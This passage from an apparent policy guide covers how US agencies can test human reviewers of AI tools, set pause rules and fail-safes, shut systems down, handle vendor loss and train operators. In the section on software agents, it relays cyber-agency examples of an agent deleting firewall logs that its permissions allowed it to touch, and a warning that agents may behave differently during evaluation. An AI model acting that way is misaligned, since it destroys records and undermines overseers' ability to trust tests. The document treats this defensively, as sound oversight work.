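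The combined rate also hid a difference between release and detention recommendations. According to the law article *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and recommendations to detain almost never. ICE later changed the software to recommend detention automatically, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarizes a later DHS OIG audit, which found that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, about 3.5%. That figure covers only detention recommendations, so it isn't comparable with the earlier two figures. The auditors sampled 266 of these releases and found that 190 lacked sufficient justification, which doesn't make those releases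 wrong but leaves an auditor with little to check.

Some reviewers override algorithms better than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, most of them no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. An agency that found reviewers like these would want to know what information they use.

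### A seeded test, step by step

In a seeded test, the agency puts cases where the AI's output is known to be wrong into the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests airport screeners this way by projecting images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot less than a target share in a month must retrain. Clinical laboratories must also process samples whose known results are withheld from them, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes.

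The benefits agency could run its own test as follows.

1. Collect mistakes that the tool has really made, from appeals and past corrections. Include subtle ones.
2. Have two senior clerks decide each case separately, and drop any case on which they disagree.
3. Build the cases around invented claimants, each with a realistic flag, score and explanation. Never plant an error in a real person's file. Use identifiers that cannot match a real account, and contact numbers that the test team answers, so that a clerk who phones to check an employer does not reach a real one.
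4. Add correct cases that look the same. Otherwise clerks may recognize the planted cases by their format, and a clerk who rejects everything would get a perfect score.
5. Give the list of planted cases to someone outside the review unit. Program the payment system to check each suspension against that list and stop any match before it changes a payment or sends a letter. Try this block on one case first, then confirm daily that nothing has passed it.
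6. Release the cases gradually over several weeks. Tell clerks that tests happen, but not when.
7. Score the results, show clerks what they missed, and retire the cases they have seen. Remove all planted cases from the agency's statistics, its fraud databases and any data it uses to retrain the tool.

An agency that cannot build a reliable block should use a separate copy of the system. This is safer for claimants, but clerks will know they are taking a test.

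Step 2 drops disputed cases because experts often disagree about what counts as an error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 decisions by a medical AI. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. If disputed cases stayed in, the test would partly measure whether clerks agree with whoever wrote the answer key.

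But removing the disputed cases also makes the test easier than the actual work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* adds that such tests plausibly overstate real detection because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting errors also makes them more common, and so easier to catch. An agency should therefore treat its catch rate on these tests as an optimistic estimate.

Published catch rates for human reviewers are scarce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) left TSA's scores out of *Aviation Security* (2016) because TSA could not supply them for every airport. GAO traced the gaps to software compatibility problems and the lack of automatic uploading. TSA also runs covert tests with people carrying mock weapons, but the results are secret. Data are also scarce for AI companies, some of which supply the government. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no public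 test of the staff who review what the companies' AI monitors flag or miss, and quotes Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the agency plants 60 errors and the clerks catch 36. The catch rate is 60%, but with only 60 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 71%, so the clerks might be missing more than half of the errors or fewer than a third.

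| Planted errors | 95% interval if clerks catch 60% | Clerk time at 12 minutes a file |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 47% to 71% | 12 hours |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 20 hours |
| 370 | 55% to 65% | 74 hours |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 200 hours |

About 370 planted errors a year, or 31 a month, would give most agencies a good enough estimate of the catch rate. With an equal number of correct cases, the test would take 148 hours of clerks' time, about 0.6% of the 24,000 hours they spend on review each year, plus the time needed to write the cases. To show that a change in procedure raised the catch rate from 60% to 70%, the agency would need roughly 360 planted errors before the change and another 360 after it.

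These figures assume that the cases are independent. Sixty variations on five mistakes provide much less information than 60 different mistakes. A small test also cannot rank individual clerks, since 60 cases divided among 17 clerks is three or four each. This limits the test's use for qualifying staff.

Planted correct cases are a poor way to measure false reversals, because even if clerks reversed none of 60, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, twice Team B's. Rechecking real reversals is more efficient. A senior clerk could recheck a random 100 of the month's 300 in 20 hours. About 80 of the 100 would be right for Team A, with an interval of 71% to 87%, and about 20 for Team B, with an interval of 13% to 29%. Review reduces the total number of errors only when most reversals are right, so this check shows whether review is reducing errors. It does not measure the errors that clerks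 failed to catch. To measure those, the agency needs planted cases or a second review.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, the agency draws a random sample of decided files and gives each to a second clerk, who sees the same documents but not the tool's score, its explanation or the first clerk's decision. A senior clerk settles any disagreement. The benefits clerks see only flagged claims, so the agency should mix in some unflagged ones. Otherwise, the second clerk will know what the tool recommended. Reviewing unflagged claims may also uncover fraud that the tool missed.

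Reviewing a sample of 800 flagged files would take 160 hours, which is more than one clerk's review time for a month. Reviewing unflagged claims and settling disagreements would take additional time. If the second review found every mistake, it would find about 18 wrong decisions by Team A, an error rate of 2.2% with an interval of 1.4% to 3.5%. It would find about 46 by Team B, with an interval of 4.3% to 7.6%. Neither interval includes 4%, the error rate without review, so the agency would know that Team A helped and Team B did not. With only 400 files, Team A's interval would reach 4.2%, and the agency could not tell whether Team A helped.

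Blind review is a slow way to measure the catch rate. Only 4% of the files contain an error by the tool, so the agency would have to spend 300 hours reviewing 1,500 files to find 60 errors. Clerks can work through 60 planted errors in 12 hours.

Second reviewers also make mistakes, and a file looks correct when both clerks agree on a wrong answer, so the measured error rate is probably too low. To help catch these errors, a senior clerk could recheck some of the files on which both clerks agreed. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* includes a similar safeguard, a senior review of a random 10% of the items that would not otherwise get one.

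Blind review is the better choice when:

- the agency does not yet know what mistakes its tool makes, since planted cases can only test for mistakes that someone thought of;
- it cannot fake the evidence, as when a clinician examines a patient;
- experts disagree about the right answer, because the review measures that disagreement;
- clerks have learned to recognize planted cases.

Blind review also helps real claimants, since the agency can restore any payment it finds it stopped wrongly. An agency with a new tool should probably start with blind review and use the errors it finds to write the planted cases.

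Michigan learned late that a second review can reveal errors in earlier fraud decisions. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, its automated system flagged 53,633 cases of unemployment insurance fraud. When the state re-examined some of them, it found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had some involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

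The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 93% and 47.5% does not measure what the staff contributed. But even with staff involvement, nearly half of the decisions were wrong. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage information, so many of the errors came from one repeated fault. A random sample of 50 decisions would have contained about 24 errors, and checking all 50 would have taken ten hours at 12 minutes a file. Instead, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

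### The monitoring duty and GAO's framework

Section 4(b)(iii) of M-25-21 requires agencies to conduct testing and periodic human review of high-impact uses, "where feasible", to find adverse impacts on the AI's performance and security. Monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its context or its data. Agencies must then make appropriate corrections and, where possible, keep the process traceable.

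OMB's wording of this duty covers the AI and does not mention the people who check it. An agency could measure its tool's error rate every month, never test its clerks, and claim to comply. The better reading combines this duty with practice (iv), which requires agencies to assess operators, and with the CAIO's duty to set up processes that measure the "performance and effectiveness" of high-impact applications. The tool in the example is equally accurate with both teams, but the benefits program makes more than twice as many mistakes with Team B. An agency that spends 2,000 hours a month on review could recheck 100 reversals in 20 hours, so "where feasible" is a weak excuse for not doing it.

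The agency also needs to repeat its tests after changing the tool, because the old planted cases may contain mistakes that the new version no longer makes. OMB defines a "significant modification" as one that would make earlier evaluations or training misleading, and such a change is a sensible trigger for a new test.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (June 2021) gives auditors questions and procedures for each of its practices. The agency could use the measures above to answer the most relevant questions.

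| GAO practice | What the benefits agency could show |
|---|---|
| 3.9 Human supervision | Clerks' workloads, and evidence that they followed the review procedure |
| 4.1 Planning | A test schedule that reflects the harm a wrong suspension can do |
| 4.2 Drift | Limits for the tool's error rate and the clerks' catch rate, set in advance |
| 4.3 Traceability | The result of each test, what the agency changed and whether it helped |
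| 4.4 Ongoing assessment | Evidence that the tool is still useful compared with the alternatives |
| 4.5 Scaling | A new blind sample before another program adopts the tool |

GAO distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change (for example, because many more claimants do gig work), from model drift, in which the same inputs no longer predict the same outcome. GAO discusses drift only in data and models, so the table's limits for human catch rates go beyond its text.

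GAO states that its framework does not set a level of acceptable performance. The framework's audit procedures for human supervision include collecting and reviewing documents and interviewing staff, but not planting errors or deciding files again. An agency with good paperwork could therefore pass without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch. GAO still recommends the framework, most recently to the Department of Veterans Affairs in *Veterans Affairs* (2025).

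The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks for more in *Human review*, part of its audit guidance. It expects organizations to log overrides with reasons and to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. But it does not set a minimum catch rate either.

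Even without an official threshold, an auditor can test an agency's own claims. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for showing that an error rate is below some level. The auditor divides three by that level and checks that many randomly chosen files. If the benefits agency claims that fewer than 1% of its final decisions are wrong, about 300 files without an error would support the claim at 95% confidence. With one error among the 300, the auditor could rule out only rates above about 1.6%.

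## Building fail-safes and shutting a system down

A tool that works well when an agency approves it can start making errors a month later because a data feed breaks or the vendor changes the model. Clerks will catch some of them, and a fail-safe limits the harm from the rest. OMB requires a fail-safe where practicable but doesn't describe one, so an agency has to begin by deciding what should happen to people when the AI stops.

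### Finding the safe state

Engineers design machines to fall automatically into a "safe state", in which the machine cannot cause the harm they fear. In an elevator, electricity holds the brake open. If the power fails, springs close the brake and the car stops.

The right state for a system to fail into depends on who could get hurt. In a power cut, the electric lock on an office exit should open so that people can escape a fire, while the lock on a vault should stay shut. Some machines cannot be made safe by stopping them. An airliner needs thrust until it lands, so its designers add a second engine instead of relying on an off switch.

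Government decisions differ in the same way. If the benefits agency stops suspending payments, claimants keep their income and the budget bears the cost. If a building manager switches off a gas alarm because it keeps giving false warnings, the people inside lose their protection. The safe state in that case is a simpler detector that is already running, or a guard with a handheld meter. A tool that approves new applications is an intermediate case. Stopping it does not deny anyone a benefit, but applicants get no money while they wait, so the agency may have to make provisional payments.

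Officials should also check how the next system handles a missing output. If payment software waits for a fraud score before it releases each payment, switching off the score would stop every payment, which is the harm the fail-safe was meant to prevent. The fix may be a single setting that treats a missing score as "no flag", but someone has to find it before an emergency.

### The mechanisms and how they fail

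**Withholding recommendations.** The tool estimates how likely each flag is to be right, and below a set level it passes the case to a clerk without a recommendation. Suppose it withholds its 1,500 least certain flags out of 10,000, and these contain 180 of the month's 400 errors. The remaining flags would be wrong 2.6% of the time instead of 4%. But a clerk might need 30 minutes to investigate a claim from the beginning, compared with 12 minutes to review a flag. The 1,500 cases would then take 750 hours instead of 300, and the extra 450 hours would be the work of almost four more clerks.

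A confidence threshold doesn't catch errors that the tool makes with high confidence. If a corrupted wage feed shows a second job for thousands of claimants, the tool will flag them with high confidence. Language models have a related weakness, because developers typically train them to produce text that people rate highly, not to recognize questions beyond their knowledge. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, from five countries in all, describes this weakness. It recommends that AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own, stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. That is sound advice, but it works only when the software detects the uncertainty.

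**Limits on volume and type.** A cap on volume requires no judgment about individual cases. The benefits tool makes about 480 recommendations per working day, so a daily cap of 700 would contain a fault that flags thousands of people overnight. The monthly data match, which brings in 5,000 files in one week, would also trip this cap, and staff would soon start lifting it without checking for a fault. That week needs its own cap. A cap on the total won't catch a fault that flags the wrong people in the usual numbers, so the agency should also monitor the mix of flags, such as the share from one county or employer. A limit on type is simpler. The tool may recommend suspending a payment, but it can't end a benefit, demand repayment or refer anyone to prosecutors.

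An agency can build in a delay before an irreversible step. For example, it could write to claimants ten days before stopping their payments. For every correct suspension, this costs about a third of a month's benefit. The delay protects claimants only if they get the letter and someone reads their reply in time. If replies wait three weeks for a clerk, payments will stop before anyone reads them, so the software should block a suspension while a reply is unread.

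An automatic pause stops the tool when its measured error rate passes a limit. The pause can come too late if the agency measures errors through appeals, which may take months, and it can be unnecessary if a small sample happens to contain many errors. Managers may also be tempted to raise the limit in a busy month, so the agency should set it in advance and let only the Chief AI Officer change it.

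**Rollback.** The cyber security agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of a system so that operators can return to one that worked well. This helps if the new version caused the fault, but the old version may do no better if the claimants or the data have changed. The agency should record the error rate of each version it keeps and periodically test each one on current files, because an old version may no longer be able to read the current record format.

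The agency needs to keep a manual process ready in case the tool is shut down. Clerks would then have to choose claims by a simple rule, such as one Social Security number appearing at two employers, and investigate each from the beginning. At 30 minutes a claim, 17 clerks could investigate about 4,080 a month, compared with the 10,200 flags they can check. Some agencies may not have even that capacity. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Clerks who only check flags will also forget how to find fraud without them, which is another reason to have them review some unflagged claims every month.

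### A pause rule for the benefits tool

Suppose officials tolerate an error rate of up to 6% in the tool's recommended suspensions, measured before the clerks' review. The usual rate is 4%. Each month, senior clerks spend 80 hours on a blind review of 400 randomly chosen recommendations.

The rule uses the 95% confidence interval around the measured error rate. If the whole interval is above 6%, the agency pauses the tool. If the measured rate is above 6% but the interval includes 6%, the agency checks more files.

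| Errors in 400 files | Measured rate | 95% interval | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6% | 4.1% to 8.8% | Continue |
| 30 | 7.5% | 5.3% to 10.5% | Enlarge the sample |
| 36 | 9% | 6.6% to 12.2% | Pause |

Staff keep the system running if they find 24 errors or fewer, enlarge the sample if they find 25 to 33, and pause the system if they find 34 or more.

With 30 errors, checking another 400 files would not settle the question. If the error rate stayed at 7.5%, the interval would run from 5.9% to 9.5%. Checking 800 more files instead, for a total of 1,200, would narrow it to between 6.1% and 9.1%, and the agency would pause the tool. Four clerks could check those 800 files in a week (160 hours of work). The agency should set a deadline of about a week, because the tool will make around 2,300 more recommendations in that time and checking can otherwise go on for months.

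The rule works reasonably well. If the true error rate rose to 9%, the first sample would trigger a pause about two-thirds of the time, lead to a larger sample in nearly all other cases, and miss the problem about 2% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 6%, the first sample would trigger a pause in about 3% of months.

The rule keeps a tool running when the evidence is unclear, though. A tool with 24 errors stays in service, although its true error rate could be as high as 8.8%. An agency could instead pause the tool unless the whole interval is below 6%. In a sample of 400, that would allow at most 14 errors. A tool running at its usual 4% makes 16 on average, so it would fail in nearly two months out of three. The stricter test is therefore impractical as a monthly check, but it suits the decision to restart a tool after a repair, when the agency already has evidence of a fault. The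 repaired tool could process 1,000 files while nobody acts on its output, and return to service if it made no more than 45 errors. A tool with a true rate of 4% would pass about four times in five.

**Monthly or weekly checks.** A fault that begins the day after a monthly check can go unnoticed for a month. If it pushed the error rate to 20%, the tool would make about 2,000 wrong recommendations before the next check, compared with about 460 if the agency checked every week. Checking 400 files a week would take about 350 hours a month, almost three clerks' time. Checking 100 files a week would take no more time than the monthly check, but the agency could pause the tool only if it found at least 11 errors. That threshold would catch a 20% error rate 99% of the time, but a 9% rate only 29% of the time.

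The agency can draw 100 files a week and pause the tool if one week has at least 11 errors or the last four weeks together have at least 34. The weekly rule catches sudden breakdowns and the four-week rule catches slow decline. Using both rules causes more false alarms than using one. A tool with an error rate of exactly 6% would trigger the weekly rule in about 4% of weeks.

Pausing the system also costs money. At a 9% error rate, 9,100 of the month's 10,000 recommendations are right. If the average payment is $600, a month's pause would let through up to $5.5 million in improper payments, some of which the agency could recover. If clerks would otherwise catch 60% of the errors, the pause would spare 360 households a wrongful suspension, at about $15,000 each. An agency that finds this too expensive should look for the source of the errors before dropping the rule. If most of them come from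 one data feed, it can pause only the flags that depend on that feed.

### Who can order a shutdown

M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue a high-impact use until they fix it if it isn't performing at an appropriate level. They must stop using the AI altogether if they cannot properly mitigate the risk. OMB does not say who gives the order to stop, or what it means to "safely" discontinue a use that fails the minimum practices.

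Agencies had to publish plans for complying with the memorandum. Three of these plans show how differently agencies have filled the gap: *U.S. Department of the Treasury Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the Environmental Protection Agency's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) and OPM's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025).

| Agency | Who can stop a system | Published steps |
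|---|---|---|
| Treasury Department | No single official named; compliance, legal, IT and risk leaders oversee the process | Suspend access, halt operations, secure data, begin remediation |
| EPA | Chief AI Officer | Terminate the system or take it offline under security policies |
| OPM | AI Governance Board, chaired by the director | Suspend the authority to operate, revoke access, archive data, update the inventory, find root causes |

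EPA has the clearest line of authority and the fewest steps. OPM is the most thorough, but its board has to meet only once a quarter, and its plan includes no procedure for acting between meetings. A board can decide whether to retire a system, but it is a poor choice for stopping one that has just started flagging honest claimants.

The rank needed to stop a system should depend on whether the system is safer running or stopped. Pausing the benefits tool needlessly costs some money, so a shift supervisor should be able to pause it at once, and the Chief AI Officer should decide on the restart. Switching off the gas alarm is dangerous, so it should require a senior official's signature and proof that the replacement is running.

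Treasury's sequence is sensible for a security breach, where the main danger is an intruder still inside the system. For a benefits tool, "suspend access" needs care, because clerks who lose access to the whole platform can't restore anyone's payments. "Remediation" could mean repairing the software, correcting the decisions it influenced, or both.

### Pending and past cases

None of the three plans covers the people whose cases the system has already touched. An agency that shuts down its fraud tool has three groups to deal with:

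- **Flags that no clerk has decided.** The agency should cancel them and keep paying. A clerk may open a new investigation, but without the tool's flag as evidence.
- **Suspensions confirmed but not yet in effect.** The agency should hold them until a second clerk has checked the source documents.
- **Suspensions already in effect.** These do the most harm and take the most work.

Suppose the monthly sample shows a 9% error rate and the previous month's sample was normal. The fault probably began in between, so the agency should recheck that month's cases. If the clerks caught 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly reversed 0.6% of its correct flags, they confirmed about 9,405 suspensions, of which 360 were wrong. Rechecking them all takes 1,881 hours. The 17 clerks have 2,040 hours a month and no new flags to review during the pause, so they can finish within the month. If they also do the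 200-hour restart test, the work will take slightly more than a month and leave no time to look for fraud by hand.

The agency can shorten the wait by sorting the files. Most of the fraud decisions Michigan reversed had relied on one method of averaging wages, and searching for a known fault like that takes minutes. Clerks could review the matching files first, then those of households that lost their whole income. If they can't finish within a few weeks, it is safer to restore all the payments first and check afterwards.

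To do any of this, the agency must be able to list every case that each version of the tool processed, so it needs to store the version number, score and input data with each decision from the first day. If it archives the data only at shutdown, as OPM plans to, it can recover only what the system has already stored.

### Drills

An agency can't be sure a shutdown plan will work until someone has tried it. The cyber security agencies advise organizations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and the same advice applies to a scoring tool.

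In a shutdown drill, staff should time how long it takes, from the supervisor's order, for the tool to send its last recommendation, for the complete payment run to go out, and for someone to produce the list of affected cases. Suppose the agency sends its payments to the bank at 6 p.m., and the drill shows that stopping the tool takes five hours because the only engineer with the password works another shift. An order given after 1 p.m. would come too late for that night's payments. The agency is unlikely to find this problem by reading the plan, but it can easily fix it by giving a second person the password.

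The first shutdown drill should use a test copy of the system. Later drills should use the live system on a quiet day, because staff won't find dependencies on a test copy, such as another program that relies on the fraud score. Two drills a year seems reasonable, with an extra one after any major change.

### Losing a vendor's model

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using products from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which gave many agencies unplanned practice in shutting down an AI system. The order came after Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump's social media post told agencies to "immediately cease" use but also allowed a six-month phase-out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Mondaq's *Developments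 In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* notes that weeks later the government still had not issued government-wide instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies had to decide for themselves how fast to act.

Their experiences varied with what they had built. The details below come from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and, for the State Department's new model, TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*.

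| Agency | Use of Claude | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved to OpenAI and Google tools "easily", a spokesman said |
| State | One of several models behind an internal chatbot | Switched to GPT-4.1, with information only up to May 2024 |
| NASA | Two chatbots, one in a pilot and one planned | Had no clear replacement and began evaluating its options |
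| OPM | Drafting and summarizing, in early trials | Stopped and expected no effect on its work |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Chat access for staff | Disabled it at once and told divisions to list their dependencies |

This was a mild test, since most of the known uses were office work. Even so, the State Department, which had designed for the loss of a vendor, ended up with a model whose knowledge was almost two years out of date. A fallback may respond but give wrong answers, so a benefits agency would have to test one before putting it into service.

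HHS had to ask its divisions what depended on Claude, and it could not have found out from the public inventories. FedScoop found that about half of 20 agencies' inventories mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude inside another company's cybersecurity product, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. An agency needs its own list of the model behind every high-impact use, including models that its contractors buy from other companies.

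On 26 March a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked the order while Anthropic's lawsuit proceeded. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) left agencies free to change vendors by lawful means. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, then restored Anthropic's products (GSA, 2026). HHS staff regained access to Claude and their earlier conversations, as TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* reports. When HHS disabled Claude, it had said it would preserve user histories, a simple step that made the shutdown reversible.

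In June, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a second loss, in which Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them. The administration lifted the restrictions about 1 July (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). Lin ruled in August that the February ban was unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). An agency that lost its model in February and relied on the courts to restore it would have waited more than a month.

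A vendor's low price can also expire. Anthropic's offer of Claude for $1 a year ended at the end of October. HHS announced that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition because only Claude met its needs. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, read this as an admission that the department depended on Claude, FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* reports. David Timm, a contracts lawyer, was not convinced by the continuity argument, because HHS had managed to "muddle through" the ban, presumably on other models. HHS described the award as a six-month bridge, according to FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*.

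On 27 October, GSA announced a new agreement that gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude, with charges based on use and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). This kind of pricing makes it cheaper to keep a standby vendor, since an agency pays almost nothing for a model it only tests. The cost rises when the standby takes over the full workload, so the agency should budget for that in advance.

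The benefits agency already has much of what it needs to test a standby model. Each month its senior clerks determine the right answer for 400 files. The agency can run a second vendor's model on the same files, which takes no clerk time, to see how many of the first tool's mistakes the second model would repeat. But the first tool flagged all 400 claims, so the agency has to add unflagged claims to the sample to learn which other claimants the second model would wrongly flag.

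### Software agents that act on their own

When a scoring tool goes wrong, a clerk gets a bad recommendation, but an agent that goes wrong may already have sent the letter and changed the record. The fullest federal advice on this problem so far is the joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber security agency, released on 1 May 2026 and that the National Security Agency helped write.

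In a hypothetical example from the cyber security agencies, an organization lets an agent handle purchasing and, to avoid friction, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits that access, and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. In another example, a user asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

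Neither agent needed the access that caused the damage. The main recommendations follow from this:

- give each agent its own identity and only the permissions that its task requires, and check them at every action instead of once at startup;
- prevent agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs;
- require a person's approval for high-stakes actions, in addition to agreement among several agents;
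- cut an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly;
- begin with little autonomy and expand it as evidence accumulates.

Agreement among agents is the weakest of these safeguards, since agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. The others are stronger because they are ordinary security practices. Permissions, for example, hold even when the model has misunderstood its instructions. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so even agents that test well need limits they cannot get around.

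The guidance also recommends, much more broadly, that organizations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. M-25-21 has no such limit, so an agency could let an agent handle benefit suspensions if the agency followed the seven minimum practices. The guidance isn't binding, but an auditor could fairly ask why an agency went against the advice of two federal security agencies.

NIST has begun an initiative on standards for AI agents and took comments on agent security until 9 March 2026 and on agent identity until 2 April, according to ExecutiveGov. The law firm Pillsbury points out that such frameworks are not binding but often influence procurement standards.

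If the benefits agency used an agent anyway, it would have to choose which actions need approval. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps per claim, such as opening records, comparing wages and drafting letters. That makes 400,000 steps over 10,000 claims. Clerks who spent five seconds approving each step would need 556 hours, almost five people's time, and would learn nothing about any claim. The agency should instead let the agent read and draft freely, but require a clerk's full 12-minute review before the agent stops a payment, the one step that hurts people.

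The payment system, not the agent's instructions, should enforce that limit. It could reject any stop-payment order that lacks a clerk's approval code, valid for one claim and one day. The agency also has to consider steps that are harmless alone but harmful together. Changing a mailing address and sending a notice are each easy to undo, but if the agent changes the address by mistake and then sends the notice there, the claimant never learns of the ten days in which to object. Address changes would therefore need approval as well, at least while a case is open.

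## Training and assessing the people who operate the system

Requiring a clerk to approve any decision to stop a payment protects claimants only if the clerk knows when to refuse. Practice (iv) requires agencies to train and assess the operators of high-impact AI. The government also offers general AI courses, which an agency can easily mistake for the required training.

### General AI courses

The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or AI Training Act, requires the general courses. OMB, working with GSA, must provide training at least once a year and update it at least every two years. The topics include how AI works, its benefits and risks, ways to reduce the risks, and future trends.

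Congress wrote the act mainly for people who buy and manage technology, such as program managers, engineers and contracting staff. It covers benefits clerks only if the agency head adds them, and it excludes the Defense Department. OMB must measure participation and collect feedback, but it does not have to test anyone. The act expires in October 2032. A bill to widen its coverage and put GSA in charge has not advanced since Representative Nancy Mace introduced it in June 2025, according to congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*.

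In section 2(e) of M-25-21, OMB says that agencies "should" use the government-wide courses to build staff skills, but the training in practice (iv) is a "must". An agency can reasonably ask a new clerk for a certificate from a government-wide course, but the certificate is not evidence of compliance with practice (iv). An auditor could ask the clerk which honest claimants this tool tends to flag and how to reject a flag, and no general course teaches either.

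### Who counts as an operator

Since OMB leaves "operator" undefined, the best guide is the purpose of the training, which is to enable people to "interpret and act on" the output and manage the associated risks. On the most natural reading, anyone whose job includes one of those three tasks is an operator, even someone who never opens the software. In the benefits agency, that would include:

- the clerks who approve or reject suspensions;
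- shift supervisors, who can pause the tool and who set the pace of work;
- senior clerks, who settle disputed files;
- phone staff, if they explain flags to claimants or can reopen a case;
- the contractor's engineer, if he or she can change the score's threshold.

Staff in different roles need different training. An hour may be enough for phone staff. Supervisors need to learn everything the clerks learn, as well as how to read an error rate and when to order a pause.

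When training staff, agencies are most likely to overlook those who see only a result. The US Marshals Service cut its active accounts with Clearview AI, a commercial face-search service, from 103 to three, according to GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), and three trained employees now run the searches for everyone else. Three people are much easier to train well than 103, and they get more practice. But the investigator who requested the search still decides what to do with the result, and may have had no training in what a match means if the agency counts only the three searchers as operators.

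Officers use the face-scanning app Mobile Fortify to run searches themselves on the street. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* repeats an explanation of the app that one officer gave a reporter during an operation in Florida. If someone has been arrested before and their photo is in a database, the officer said, "we'll get a hit". The explanation leaves out false matches and outdated records.

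A coalition letter signed by EPIC and others quotes the most recent DHS policy the signatories knew of, under which a face match may not be the "sole basis" for law enforcement or civil enforcement action. A short course for field officers could consist largely of that rule and practice in applying it, including what else to check and what to do when a person's documents contradict the app.

### What to teach

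The wording of practice (iv) is a usable outline for a course.

| OMB's words | What clerks learn | What they practice |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the output | What the score measures, how often flags are wrong, and which records the tool cannot see | Explaining why the tool flagged a claim and what evidence would disprove the flag |
| Act on it | Which documents to open first, how to reject a flag, and how to explain a suspension to a claimant | Rejecting a flag and restoring a payment on a test copy |
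| Manage the risks | How to tell a single mistake from a fault, whom to alert, and how to work without the tool | Finding the shared error in a batch of files and reporting it |

**What a score means.** A score of 91 may not mean a 91% chance of fraud, since some tools only rank claims against each other, but many clerks will read it that way. The agency should give clerks the actual error rates from its own checks. Suppose the tool flags claims that score 80 or more, and the month's 10,000 flags divide as follows:

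| Score | Flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 84 | 1,500 | 180 | 12% |
| 85 to 94 | 5,500 | 180 | 3.3% |
| 95 to 100 | 3,000 | 40 | 1.3% |

The error rates in this table are averages, and some groups of flags within a band can have much higher rates. Suppose that 100 of the flags in the top band concern people whose employer had just changed payroll companies, so that one job appears in the records as two. If 20 of those flags are wrong, the error rate for that group is 20%, not 1.3%. A clerk who knows only the table would check a flag with a score of 97 less carefully, even in this group. Clerks therefore need to learn the known error patterns as well as the averages, with two or three real examples of each, which appeals and blind reviews will supply. They should also learn that a claim without a flag can still be wrong.

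**Reporting a fault.** If a mistake affects 300 files, a clerk who rejects one wrong flag protects only one claimant and has to report the mistake to protect the others. The agency could ask for a report whenever a clerk sees three similar errors in a week. The report would list the case numbers, the tool's version and the document that contradicts the flag, and would go to a supervisor who can pause the tool. Someone should tell the clerk what came of the report, because people stop filing reports that nobody answers.

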